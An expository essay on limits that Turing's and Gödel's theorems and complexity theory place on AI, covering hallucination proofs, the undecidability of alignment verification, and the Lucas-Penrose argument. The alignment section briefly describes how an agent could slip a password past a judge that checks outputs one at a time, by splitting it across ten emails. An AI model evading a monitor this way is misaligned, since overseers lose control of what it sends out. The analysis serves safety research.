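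For large enough n, the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZF (or ZFC with the axiom of choice), can't determine the value of S(n) if they are consistent. Take a machine that lists ZF's proofs and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs for ever, but ZF can't prove that it does, because by Gödel's *second* theorem a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose the machine has n states and ZF proves that S(n) is some number k. ZF can also confirm that the machine is still running after k steps, so ZF could prove that the machine never stops, and therefore that ZF is consistent. This contradicts Gödel's theorem, so ZF can't prove the value of S(n) for this n. The same is true for every larger n, because you can always add states that the machine never uses.

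*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, by Yedidia and Aaronson, gave the first explicit value of n in 2016, with a machine of 7,910 states. According to *Logical independence*, a page on the bbchallenge collaboration's wiki, the record for the smallest n was 432 from August 2025. In October 2026 it fell four times in eleven days, to 335, 254, 230 and then 215. bbchallenge credits the 215-state machine to Vladimir Reshetnikov. The discoverers of the 254- and 230-state machines used ChatGPT, and Claude helped to write machine-checkable proofs for the last three machines.

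215 is the smallest n for which anyone is known to have shown this, but the true threshold may be much lower. Aaronson has suggested in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that it might be 7, 8 or 9. S(215) is still a definite whole number. A stronger theory might prove its value, though mathematicians would then need a reason to trust that theory.

### What to check before applying a theorem

A theorem about all programs may not apply to a particular AI system. Whether it does depends on whether the problem covers all programs, whether the system must always answer, whether it may make errors, whether its users can restrict the instances it is given, and how common the hard instances are.

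The halting proof works only if D is among the instances. A program that has a fixed memory of b bits and receives no input after it starts has at most 2ᵇ states. It either stops within 2ᵇ steps or returns to an earlier state and repeats forever. A larger program can therefore, in principle, decide the halting problem for all such programs. The D built from this larger program doesn't fit into b bits, so it isn't a counterexample.

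The theorems can be relevant even though real computers are finite. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot to the class of all finite hardware configurations. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether the formula is true in some finite world. A program can check all worlds of any one size, but no program can settle the question for all sizes together. A problem can also be undecidable when it concerns only one AI system. If an agent will run any program a user pastes in, however long, then deciding whether it will finish a given task includes the halting problem.

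A system that may abstain can avoid errors altogether. For example, to decide whether a program halts, a checker could run it for up to a million steps and answer "yes" if it stops, "no" if it returns to exactly the same configuration as before, and "don't know" otherwise. This checker is never wrong, but it leaves many instances open.

A checker that must always answer will be wrong about infinitely many instances. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it perfect, which is impossible. These mistakes may still be rare. For example, a program that is wrong only about multiples of a trillion makes infinitely many mistakes, but most users would never encounter one.

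Restricting the class of programs often helps most. Programmers can choose to write in a language where the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts. Every program in such a language stops, so the answer to the halting problem is always "yes".

How often hard instances occur is an empirical question. Of the 181 million five-state machines, 13 needed individual proofs, or about one in 14 million. That rate is encouraging if your instances resemble a random sample, but less so if you care about a few special ones, such as the machine for Goldbach's conjecture, or if an opponent chooses them.

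### Must language models hallucinate?

A language model "hallucinates" when it produces a plausible falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can be free of such errors. In their set-up, a "ground truth" is a computable function f that assigns one correct answer to every question. A model passes through a series of states as it trains on examples of questions with their correct answers. It hallucinates with respect to f if, in every one of those states, it gives some question an answer that differs from f's. The proof is a *diagonal argument*, like Turing's:

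1. List all the states of the model and all possible questions.
2. Look at the answer that state number i gives to question number i, and define the correct answer to that question as something else.
3. Every state is now wrong about at least one question. The function f is computable, because a program can work out the model's answers and change them.

A small change produces more errors. If the correct answer to question i differs from the answers of *all* states up to number i, then each state is wrong about all but finitely many questions.

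The proof is correct, but it builds f out of the model's own answers. If the model gives Paris as the capital of France, f may require Rome. Xu and colleagues prove that for every model there is some ground truth about which it is wrong, not that every model is wrong about the actual facts. For any one computable f, a program that computes f makes no errors. Their theorem therefore concerns learning, and it means that no training procedure can learn every computable function from examples. To extend the result to real language models, they add that their formal world is "a part of the real world". But the real world has one set of facts, and the proof doesn't show that any particular model must get some of those facts wrong.

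One of their examples avoids this difficulty because its correct answers are fixed in advance. Turing and Church showed that a model that answers "yes" or "no" to every question of the form "Does this formula of first-order logic follow from that one?" must sometimes be wrong. Their result applies to every program, but it gives no reason to expect errors on factual questions such as people's birthdays.

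Whether every model must hallucinate depends on how abstentions are counted. Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination because it differs from the correct answer. In their discussion, they relax this and accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they maintain that a model that answers even some questions outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". Kalai and colleagues reply with a simple system that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for well-formed sums, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Under the relaxed definition, this system would hallucinate in a world where 3 + 8 is not 11, but that doesn't make it hallucinate in the actual world.

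Xu and colleagues say their theorem for arbitrary models doesn't apply once a model can draw on outside knowledge, such as a database, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A fair reading of the theorem is that a model trained only on examples can't be right about everything in every conceivable world.

Kalai and colleagues also have a lower bound on errors, which comes from statistics. It concerns *base models*, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have had no further training. Suppose somebody mixes true statements from that text with an equal number of random plausible errors, and sorts them by whether the model gives each one more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when it writes text is then at least

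2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ.

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that the model might produce. For birthdays their ratio is small, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration, that is, how far the model's probabilities are out of line with how often such statements occur in the text. The usual training method pushes δ towards zero. So if the model sorts a fifth of the statements wrongly and the other terms are negligible, at least 40 per cent of what it writes is wrong. For arbitrary facts there is a simpler rule of thumb. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text occur there only once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

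The bound allows a model to make few errors if δ is large, for instance if it says "I don't know" far more often than people do in the training text. Developers could train models to do this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark every answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. They propose to state a confidence level t in the instructions, give one point for a correct answer and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one, which is nine points when t is 90 per cent. A guess with probability p of being right then raises the expected score only if p is greater than t.

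Even a model that has to answer may rarely be wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the diagonal argument but concerns the probability of an error rather than the number of questions that could cause one. According to Karpowicz's *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), that paper's result holds when the training data are good and plentiful enough. That condition may be hard to meet for obscure facts.

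Karpowicz's own impossibility theorems are of another kind. He treats the parts of a model as competitors, each with partial knowledge, whose contributions combine into an answer. He lists four desirable properties of the combination: it reports the parts' knowledge truthfully, adds no confidence they didn't supply, keeps every relevant part involved, and gives the best answer the knowledge allows. Under stated conditions, such as when the parts compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them achieves all four.

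Karpowicz's proofs use results about auctions and averages, not undecidability. He compares his theorems with Gödel's, but only as speculation, "not as premises or consequences of the formal theorems". He also points out that an answer with excess confidence may still be true. So his paper can't support the claim that Gödel proved hallucination inevitable, or even that every model must state falsehoods.

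### Is alignment undecidable?

Here, an AI system is *aligned* if it does what its makers intended. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used computability theory to argue that no program can determine in general whether an AI system would harm people. Melo and colleagues give a version of the argument that is easy to examine. They assume a program called a judge, which takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They call a model aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input, and ask whether a verifier can tell whether any given model is aligned.

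No verifier can correctly decide whether every possible model is aligned, in the sense of never producing an unacceptable output. The proof works the same way as the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Somebody could write a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own text. If the verifier returns "aligned", the model produces an unacceptable output. If it returns "misaligned", the model produces only acceptable outputs, so the verifier is wrong in both cases. Rice's theorem gives the same conclusion, since being aligned in this sense depends only on a program's outputs, and some programs are aligned while others aren't.

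The theorem is sound, but few developers need a verifier that works on every possible program. They could use one that sometimes returns "can't tell" and decline to release the model when it does. They could also accept a verifier that wrongly rejects many safe models, provided that it never passes a dangerous one. They can also choose what to build. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made a similar point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which says that the mathematical argument by Alfonseca and colleagues does not preclude practical work on safety. As stated, Gumbau Mezquita's theorem rules out only certification that is infallible, complete and tractable all at once.

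Less careful forms of the argument remain popular. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI system will behave unpredictably. A system that can run any program has some behaviour that no single method can predict in every case. But so does an ordinary laptop, and people predict what their laptops will do well enough to rely on them.

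Melo and colleagues accept the undecidability result and propose to avoid the problem by design. They would start from components that are proved to be aligned and combine them only by operations that preserve alignment. They also describe a filter in which a judge examines the output of a standard neural network, which always stops because it performs a fixed number of operations. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a substitute that is known to be acceptable. The resulting system is aligned by construction, provided the judge's verdicts are correct.

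An agent is harder to handle because it runs a model in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest reducing the system's reward by a penalty that grows over time until it outweighs anything the system could gain by continuing. The counter is safer because the penalty works only if the system actually pursues the reward its makers specified, and the verifier was supposed to find out whether it does.

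They also claim that once a system is guaranteed to stop, its alignment becomes decidable. This is true if the number of relevant inputs is finite, but a guarantee of stopping is not enough by itself. For any program M, one can write a second program that receives a number n, runs M for n steps, and produces an unacceptable output if M has stopped by then and an acceptable one otherwise. The second program stops on every input, but it is aligned exactly when M never stops, so a verifier that worked for all such programs would solve the halting problem. Melo and colleagues' example has finitely many inputs because their length is fixed. A fixed limit on the number of steps also makes the number of relevant inputs finite, since a system can read only so much before it has to stop.

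Even then, checking every input by brute force is infeasible. A message of 1,000 characters at eight bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems to keep the number of cases around 2⁸⁰. A million computers each checking a billion cases a second would need about 38 years to check them all. Their filter avoids this work because it examines only the outputs the system produces.

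The filter, however, depends entirely on the judge, a program that somebody has to write to recognise unacceptable outputs. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing it is the main difficulty in practice. A judge that checks one output at a time may also miss harm that several outputs cause together. For example, an agent could send a password one character at a time in ten emails, each of which might look harmless.

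The paper's title overstates its argument. The preprint had a more cautious title, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. According to both versions, decidability is only a starting point and doesn't solve the alignment problem. Even a verifier that is always correct may classify a system as misaligned, and the developers would then have to find out how to build a better system.

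## Whether the theorems separate machines from people

The theorems of Turing and Gödel limit every program. They give people an advantage over programs only if people are free of those limits, and neither theorem establishes whether they are. Lucas and Penrose argue that people are. Most logicians and philosophers who have examined their argument reject it, but they disagree about where it goes wrong.

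### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine is "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". It has finitely many types of operation and starting assumptions, so somebody could write them all down as the rules and axioms of a system F. Whatever the machine can output as a truth of arithmetic is a theorem of F.
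2. If F is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, there is a statement that F can't prove, its *Gödel sentence* G(F). In effect, G(F) states "This formula is unprovable in F".
3. We can see that G(F) is true, because F can't prove it and that is all it states.
4. So for every consistent machine that does arithmetic, there is a truth that the machine can't produce and a mind can see.
5. A complete model of the mind would have to do everything a mind can do.
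6. So no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Lucas anticipates several ways to improve the machine. Its makers could add G(F) as an axiom, but the new machine then has a Gödel sentence of its own. They could program it to keep adding Gödel sentences forever, but a finite rule still generates the new axioms, so they belong to a formal system that has its own Gödel sentence. A randomising device doesn't help, because it may choose only among steps that the rules allow. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent specifies a machine, Lucas points to something it can't do, and the opponent may revise the machine as often as he likes. Lucas later called the argument "a schema for constructing a disproof", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*.

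Penrose made the case more persuasive in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He considers what mathematicians can perceive in principle, so their everyday slips don't matter. He also gives a reason to think we can see the truth of Gödel sentences. A mathematician who accepts every theorem of ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, as true must also accept that "0 = 1" is not a theorem, and therefore that ZF is consistent. But if ZF is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. Her trust in ZF therefore commits her to a claim that ZF can't prove, and the same would happen with any other system she trusted.

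Penrose (1996), replying to critics of the second book, concludes that mathematicians do not find truths by using "a knowably sound algorithm". (An algorithm is *sound* if everything it outputs is true.) He argues that if no computer can do what mathematicians do, then some physical process in the brain must be one that no computer can simulate. He looks for this process in the poorly understood area between quantum and classical physics.

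### Fallible people and the next machine

Turing had already discussed an argument of this kind in 1950, calling it "the mathematical objection". He pointed out that people often give wrong answers too, and that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of similar limits. He added that anyone who finds a question a machine can't answer correctly has beaten only "the one machine over which we have scored our petty triumph", a phrase Lucas quotes. Another machine might answer that question correctly.

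Lucas replies that he never claimed to beat all machines at once. To show that a mind is not a particular machine, he needs only one difference between them, and he thinks he can find one for any machine. His logic is right, as the table of three machines and three questions showed. But even if his whole argument is sound, it doesn't identify any question that people can answer and no machine can, so nobody can use it to predict that AI will never prove a particular theorem.

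Turing's point about human limits is harder to answer. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated it with a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. The sentence is therefore true, and everyone else can consistently say so. Few people would conclude that everyone else has a mental power Lucas lacks. He can't consistently assert the sentence because it is about him, just as F, if it is consistent, can't prove G(F) because G(F) is about F.

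It isn't even clear that people could keep winning Lucas's game. His opponent can add infinitely many Gödel sentences, collect them all into one system and start again, and then collect those collections. To keep up, Lucas has to recognise and describe each new stage, which requires counting through larger and larger infinite numbers. The philosopher Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, suggests that the procedure eventually becomes too complex for us. Nobody has shown that people can carry on without limit, although Lucas says that the mind "always has the last word".

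### Whether we know that we are consistent

Most critics attack the premise that we can see that G(F) is true. We can prove only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove that too, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960. To conclude that G(F) is true, we also need to know that F is consistent. We have good grounds for believing that simple systems of arithmetic are consistent, but Lucas needs to know this about whichever system is supposed to match all of a person's mathematical ability, and that system might be as complicated as a brain.

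Feeling sure that a system's axioms are true doesn't establish that its Gödel sentence is true. The logician Gottlob Frege built a system on axioms about sets that seemed obvious, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its Gödel sentence, which is true only if the system can't prove it. So anyone who thought they could see that the Gödel sentence of Frege's system was true was mistaken.

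Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answers that our inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". An inconsistent formal system proves every statement, but people don't assert just anything, and they withdraw a claim when they find it leads to a contradiction. He concludes that people are fallible rather than inconsistent, and claims that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's results. Penrose similarly argues that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that what matters is the ideal standard by which they do so.

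But self-correction makes more difference than either of them allows. Lucas discusses a proposal by the logician Hartley Rogers for a machine that adds unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, to its axioms and drops any that turn out to cause a contradiction. A very simple program works in a similar way. For each program, it starts by asserting that the program never stops. It also runs all the programs side by side and withdraws the assertion about any that stops. It eventually withdraws every false assertion and never withdraws a true one.

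No program can list the surviving assertions, since such a list would solve the halting problem. Gödel's theorem concerns statements that a program can list, so it doesn't apply to them. They include, for every consistent system, the assertion that a search for a contradiction in it never stops. The program is very bad at mathematics, because it starts with wild guesses and can never determine which of its remaining assertions are final. But Penrose asks how people could approach an ideal that is beyond computation if they were themselves computers, and this program approaches such an ideal by making mistakes and correcting them.

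A person could also be a consistent machine without being able to tell which one. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made this point against Lucas in 1967, and Chalmers develops it against Penrose. Chalmers grants, for the sake of argument, that human reasoning is fundamentally sound. Penrose's argument then requires us to know that a particular system F is sound, and we might know this in two ways.

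One way is to know that F captures our reasoning. We couldn't discover this by introspection. Brain scientists might discover it, but they would be using observations as well as the methods of proof in F. A machine could also, without contradiction, learn from outside a fact about itself that it couldn't have proved unaided.

The other way is to examine F and see that it is sound. Penrose thought we could do this, because F would consist of axioms that we find obviously true and rules that we find obviously valid. Chalmers objects that F might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program. Chalmers therefore accepts that we don't use an algorithm we can know to be sound, but holds that we may use a sound one whose soundness we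 can't recognise.

Penrose admits that this is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. The algorithm would have to handle mathematics beyond ZF, which was of no use to our remote ancestors, so he doubts that natural selection could have produced such an algorithm. He thinks that selection favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. Present language models weaken this argument somewhat. Some of them solve difficult mathematical problems, although nobody can read a set of axioms off their parameters. They make mistakes, so they aren't the sound algorithm Penrose has in mind, but their success suggests that a program can acquire mathematical ability without anyone being able to inspect its principles.

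### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which most of its reviewers overlooked. It doesn't require us to examine F and see that it is sound. In the version that Penrose defended in 1996, "I am F" is short for "F captures all the methods of mathematical proof that people could in principle use". A mathematician then reasons like this:

1. Suppose that I am F.
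2. Then F is sound, because the methods of proof available to people are sound. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. That axiom is true on my supposition, so F′ is sound too.
3. F′ is therefore consistent, and its Gödel sentence G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove G(F′).
5. But I have just derived G(F′) from the supposition that I am F. F′ has that supposition as an axiom and has all my methods of proof, so F′ *can* prove G(F′).
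6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. I can reason in the same way about any other system.

Chalmers thinks that this argument avoids the obvious flaws of the earlier ones. He traces the trouble to the belief that our own methods are sound, which he thinks leads to a contradiction by itself. Let B(A) mean that a reasoner believes the statement A. Suppose that the reasoner can do ordinary arithmetic and can assert the following with complete certainty:

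- B(A), whenever it can assert A.
- B(A) ∧ B(A → C) → B(C). It draws simple logical conclusions from its beliefs.
- B(A) → B(B(A)). When it believes something, it believes that it does.
- ¬B(0 = 1). It is consistent.

Gödel's method gives a statement S that is equivalent to ¬B(S), or "I do not believe S". The reasoner can argue: "If I believed S, I would believe that I believe it. I would also believe that I don't, because that is what S means. From this contradiction, I would come to believe that 0 = 1. But I am consistent, so I don't believe S." This conclusion is S itself, so the reasoner has asserted S. By the first item, it can then assert B(S), which contradicts the ¬B(S) it has just asserted.

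No step in Chalmers's argument assumes that the reasoner is a computer. If he is right, even a mind that no machine could imitate can't be certain of its own consistency in this way. He credits the idea to Daryl McCullough, who also reviewed the book in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (1995).

Penrose replies that the certainty need only cover statements of the form "this program never stops". If the reasoner isn't a program, "I do not believe S" doesn't have that form, so the contradiction doesn't arise. His example is an imaginary reasoner that outputs exactly the true statements of this form and trusts itself to do so. This reasoner is consistent, but no program could do what it does, so the example shows only that a mind already beyond computation could trust itself without contradiction.

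Suppose instead that the reasoner is the program F and knows it. "I do not believe S" then means that F never outputs S, or equivalently that a program searching F's outputs for S never stops. This statement has the permitted form, so the contradiction returns. Penrose is therefore right that trusting oneself isn't always contradictory, but his second argument refutes the combination of "I am F" with certainty that one's own methods are sound. He gives up "I am F", but somebody who believes that people are machines can give up the certainty instead.

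Logicians have also had trouble stating the argument exactly. Step 2 includes the claim that F′ is sound, meaning that its theorems are true, and some of those theorems may themselves be about truth and proof. Standard theories avoid paradoxes such as "this sentence is not true" by not applying the word "true" to sentences that contain it. According to Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Penrose's argument needs notions of truth and provability without this restriction. Shapiro argues in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* that the premises are inconsistent if there is no restriction at all, and that the usual restrictions either invalidate the reasoning or require further assumptions. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern found that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. He constructed a theory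 in which Penrose's general strategy works, but he considers the resulting argument implausible because it relies on an odd feature of that theory.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorem in a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society. He argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are *absolutely unsolvable*. Such a problem is a single statement that people could never prove or refute by any method.

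*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) gives the first half an exact meaning. The mathematical outputs of an idealised human mind differ from those of every idealised finite machine. "Idealised" means without limits on time and memory. Gödel also assumed that this mind makes no mistakes.

The argument is short. Let K be the set of arithmetical statements that the idealised mind can prove. Since the mind makes no mistakes, all of them are true. Gödel's theorem implies that no program can list exactly the true statements of arithmetic. There are then two cases:

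- Some program lists K. K can't include every truth, so the mind can't prove some true statement. It can't refute that statement either, because it proves only truths. The statement is absolutely unsolvable.
- No program lists K. The mind then surpasses every machine.

Gödel's theorem doesn't settle which half of the disjunction is true, or whether both are. If the idealised mind could prove exactly what ZF proves about arithmetic, and ZF proves only truths there, the second half would be true and the first false. If it could prove every arithmetical truth, the first half would be true and the second false. If it could prove all the true statements of the form "this program never stops" and nothing else, both halves would be true. Gödel leaned towards the first half because of a philosophical conviction about the power of human reason, whereas Lucas and Penrose try to derive the first half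 from the theorem.

Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, objects that nothing about actual people follows from Gödel's disjunction. Gödel assumed that human reasoning is infallible and proceeds only by formal rules, and psychologists have plenty of evidence against both assumptions. Gödel meant the disjunction to apply to an idealised mind, so the objection doesn't refute it, but you can't use it to compare a language model with actual mathematicians.

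### A machine that is accurate, trusted and as good as people

A recent theorem uses the same ideas but avoids the claim that people outdo every machine. It appears in Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, a paper published at the FORC conference in 2026. It concerns systems that may answer "don't know", and it rests on three definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if, on every instance, it either answers correctly or abstains.
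- A group of people *trust* a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- A system is *human-level* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

According to the theorem, no accurate system that people trust can be human-level. The tasks it covers include deciding whether a program is *well-behaved*, meaning that it stops on every input. The basic proof is for a system A that always stops and doesn't use random numbers. The proof uses a program R, which resembles the program D in the halting proof. R runs A on the question "Is R well-behaved?", then loops forever if A answers "well-behaved" and stops if A gives any other answer.

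Two lemmas follow. First, if A is accurate, R is well-behaved. If A answered "well-behaved", R would go into its loop and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore answers something else, and R stops. Second, an accurate A has to abstain about R, because either answer, "well-behaved" or "not well-behaved", would be false.

The full proof also covers systems that use random numbers or may run forever. In this version, R takes as input a program P and a step-by-step record of a supposed run of A on P, rather than running A itself. R checks whether the record is valid and ends with the answer "well-behaved". If so, R runs P on that same input and outputs "Not" followed by whatever P outputs. Otherwise, R stops immediately. If A is accurate, R always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly called P well-behaved.

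Suppose that some valid record ends with A calling R itself well-behaved. Given R and that record as input, R would have to output "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible for a program that stops. Panigrahy and Sharan state this second lemma without requiring A to be accurate, but the proof needs that condition. An inaccurate A could call R well-behaved, and R would then run copies of itself for ever without outputting anything.

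The first lemma shows only that if A is accurate, R is well-behaved. To get from there to the theorem, people who trust A assume that it is accurate and conclude that R is well-behaved. Panigrahy and Sharan count this as a provably correct solution, even when the trust comes from testing rather than proof. In that case the solution depends on an unproved assumption, and mathematicians wouldn't normally call it a proof that R is well-behaved.

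Making the same assumption wouldn't help A. If A reasoned from "A is accurate" to the answer "well-behaved", R would loop and the answer would be wrong. But this happens because R consults A, not because A is a machine. A second machine, B, could answer "well-behaved" when the question is about R and otherwise copy A. If A is accurate, so is B, and B solves the instance that A couldn't. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a new system could do this, but point out that somebody could then write a new version of R that consults the new system.

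The same trick works on people. Suppose that a device phones Alice and asks, "Will this device stop?" If she says yes, the device runs for ever. If she says anything else, or nothing for a minute, it stops. If Alice is accurate, the device will stop, but she can't truthfully say so. Bob, who trusts Alice, can. So can a machine that assumes Alice is accurate. The table shows who can correctly answer "yes, it will stop", provided that A and Alice are both accurate and everybody, including the machines, assumes so:

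| | Program R, which consults A | Device that phones Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | no | yes |
| Machine B | yes | yes |
| Alice | yes | no |
| Bob | yes | yes |

The theorem doesn't cover Alice, because it applies only to programs. But if we apply the definition of "human-level" to her, she fails it, because Bob has a solution that she can't give. This makes the definition a strange measure of human ability, since Alice is accurate and trusted.

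Two further results extend the theorem to limited running times and to systems that aren't perfectly accurate. The first concerns whether a program stops within a fixed number of steps, T. For every T, there is a program on which A has to abstain unless it runs for almost T steps itself, although people who trust A have a short proof that the program doesn't stop within T steps. If T is 10³⁰, no existing computer could run for that many steps. The second result replaces accuracy with *calibration*, which here means that the system's stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the true ones. For every calibrated system that always stops, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 99 per cent, yet the system always abstains on it. Both proofs use programs that query the system about themselves, so a second machine could again do what the person does.

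Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people reason better than AI in general. They say that less strict versions of the three properties may well be compatible, and that a system could solve a vast number of interesting instances despite the theorem. The theorem implies that a verifier that is never wrong must sometimes abstain on a question you could answer using the fact that it is never wrong, which is a minor limitation for most purposes.

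### A test for arguments of this kind

An argument that uses Gödel's or Turing's theorem to put people ahead of machines may depend on an assumption that the person is allowed to make and the machine isn't. This can be tested by giving a machine everything the person has to know or assume to answer the question. It should be a different machine from the one the question is about, because the person isn't the subject of the question either. If this second machine can answer, the theorem hasn't separated people from machines.

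Lucas's argument assumes that F is consistent. A second machine with F's axioms plus the axiom "F is consistent" can prove G(F) in a few lines. Lucas could reply that people learn that F is consistent through an insight no machine could have. Perhaps they do, but Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think so, and he would need a separate argument.

The test is also useful outside philosophy. Suppose a software company says that no system can prove its own consistency, so a person has to check whatever its AI system certifies. The person can't vouch for her own reliability either, and a second AI system could check the first. Gödel's theorem might inspire a rule that no one should be the only judge of their own work, but it doesn't show whether a person or another machine should do the checking. To decide that, the company could plant faults in the software and compare how many each of them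 finds.

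## Problems that are solvable in principle but too costly in practice

The theorems of Turing and Gödel hold even if a computer has unlimited time. *Computational complexity theory* studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and people also use its results to argue that AI will hit a ceiling. Many of these results depend on an unproved conjecture, and most concern only the worst case.

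### Hard formulas and easy ones

The standard example is *satisfiability*, or SAT: given a formula built from yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not", decide whether some assignment of "yes" and "no" to the variables makes the formula true. With 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰ assignments, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to try one by one.

Checking one assignment, however, is fast. Complexity theorists call a method fast if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the instance's size n, such as n² or n³. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast method. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a fast method can check. For SAT, the certificate is an assignment that makes the formula true.

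In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that SAT is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is in NP and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. One such problem is deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols, so a very efficient method for SAT would find proofs of any reasonable length.

If P and NP differ, no program can settle every SAT formula within a number of steps that is a fixed power of the formula's size. Most experts believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it, so this ceiling, which has form D, is conditional. It doesn't establish which formulas are hard, or whether anybody needs to solve them.

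Suppose the 300 variables stand for software packages that a computer may or may not install. One rule requires package 1, and other rules require package 2 if package 1 is installed, package 3 if package 2 is installed, and so on. A SAT solver sets the first variable to "yes", which forces the second, then the third, and it finishes after 300 easy deductions. When nothing is forced, the solver guesses a value and follows the consequences. If it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and adds a rule that forbids the combination of values responsible. If that combination involves ten variables, the new rule eliminates about 2 × 10⁸⁷ assignments at once. Engineers who check chip designs use such solvers on formulas with hundreds of thousands, and sometimes millions, of variables.

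Other formulas of modest size are also too hard for the same solvers. One example describes 18 pigeons and 17 holes, with a variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, or 306 variables in total. The formula is true only if every pigeon is in some hole and no two pigeons share one, which is impossible because there are more pigeons than holes. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that a program needs exponentially many steps to refute such formulas if it reasons only by *resolution*, a rule that combines two "or" statements into a third. Most solvers reason in essentially this way. A program that can count the pigeons and holes finishes immediately. So the number of variables is a poor guide to how long a formula takes to solve, and a formula that is hard for one method may be easy for another.

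### Why proofs might stay hard to find

The philosophers Dean and Naibo use results from both computability and complexity theory to argue that settling open questions in mathematics will remain difficult for AI. They are updating an argument that James Lighthill and Michael Rabin made in the 1970s. It has three premises:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of the provability problem accurately measures how difficult this is.
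2. For a wide range of axioms, including the usual ones, the provability problem has high complexity.
3. If a problem has high complexity, it is inherently difficult to decide arbitrary instances of it with any hardware that people can build and use.

They conclude that AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of one of the central goals of mathematics.

Deciding whether a statement can be proved from a given set of axioms is an undecidable problem for the standard axioms of set theory, and even where it is decidable it can take an enormous number of steps. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is decidable, but Michael Rabin and Michael Fischer proved in 1974 that there is a constant c such that every decision program for it needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statement of length n, once n is large enough. If c were one tenth and a length of 100 symbols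 were large enough, the number of steps would exceed 10³⁰⁸. This result doesn't depend on whether P and NP differ. Rabin and Fischer also showed that some true statements of this arithmetic have no proof of manageable length, so a mathematician couldn't write one out either.

Dean and Naibo defend the third premise against the objection that neural networks do many calculations in parallel. They reply that any actual chip has a fixed number of processors. A million processors can make a method at most a million times faster, and if the method tries every assignment, adding twenty variables cancels that gain.

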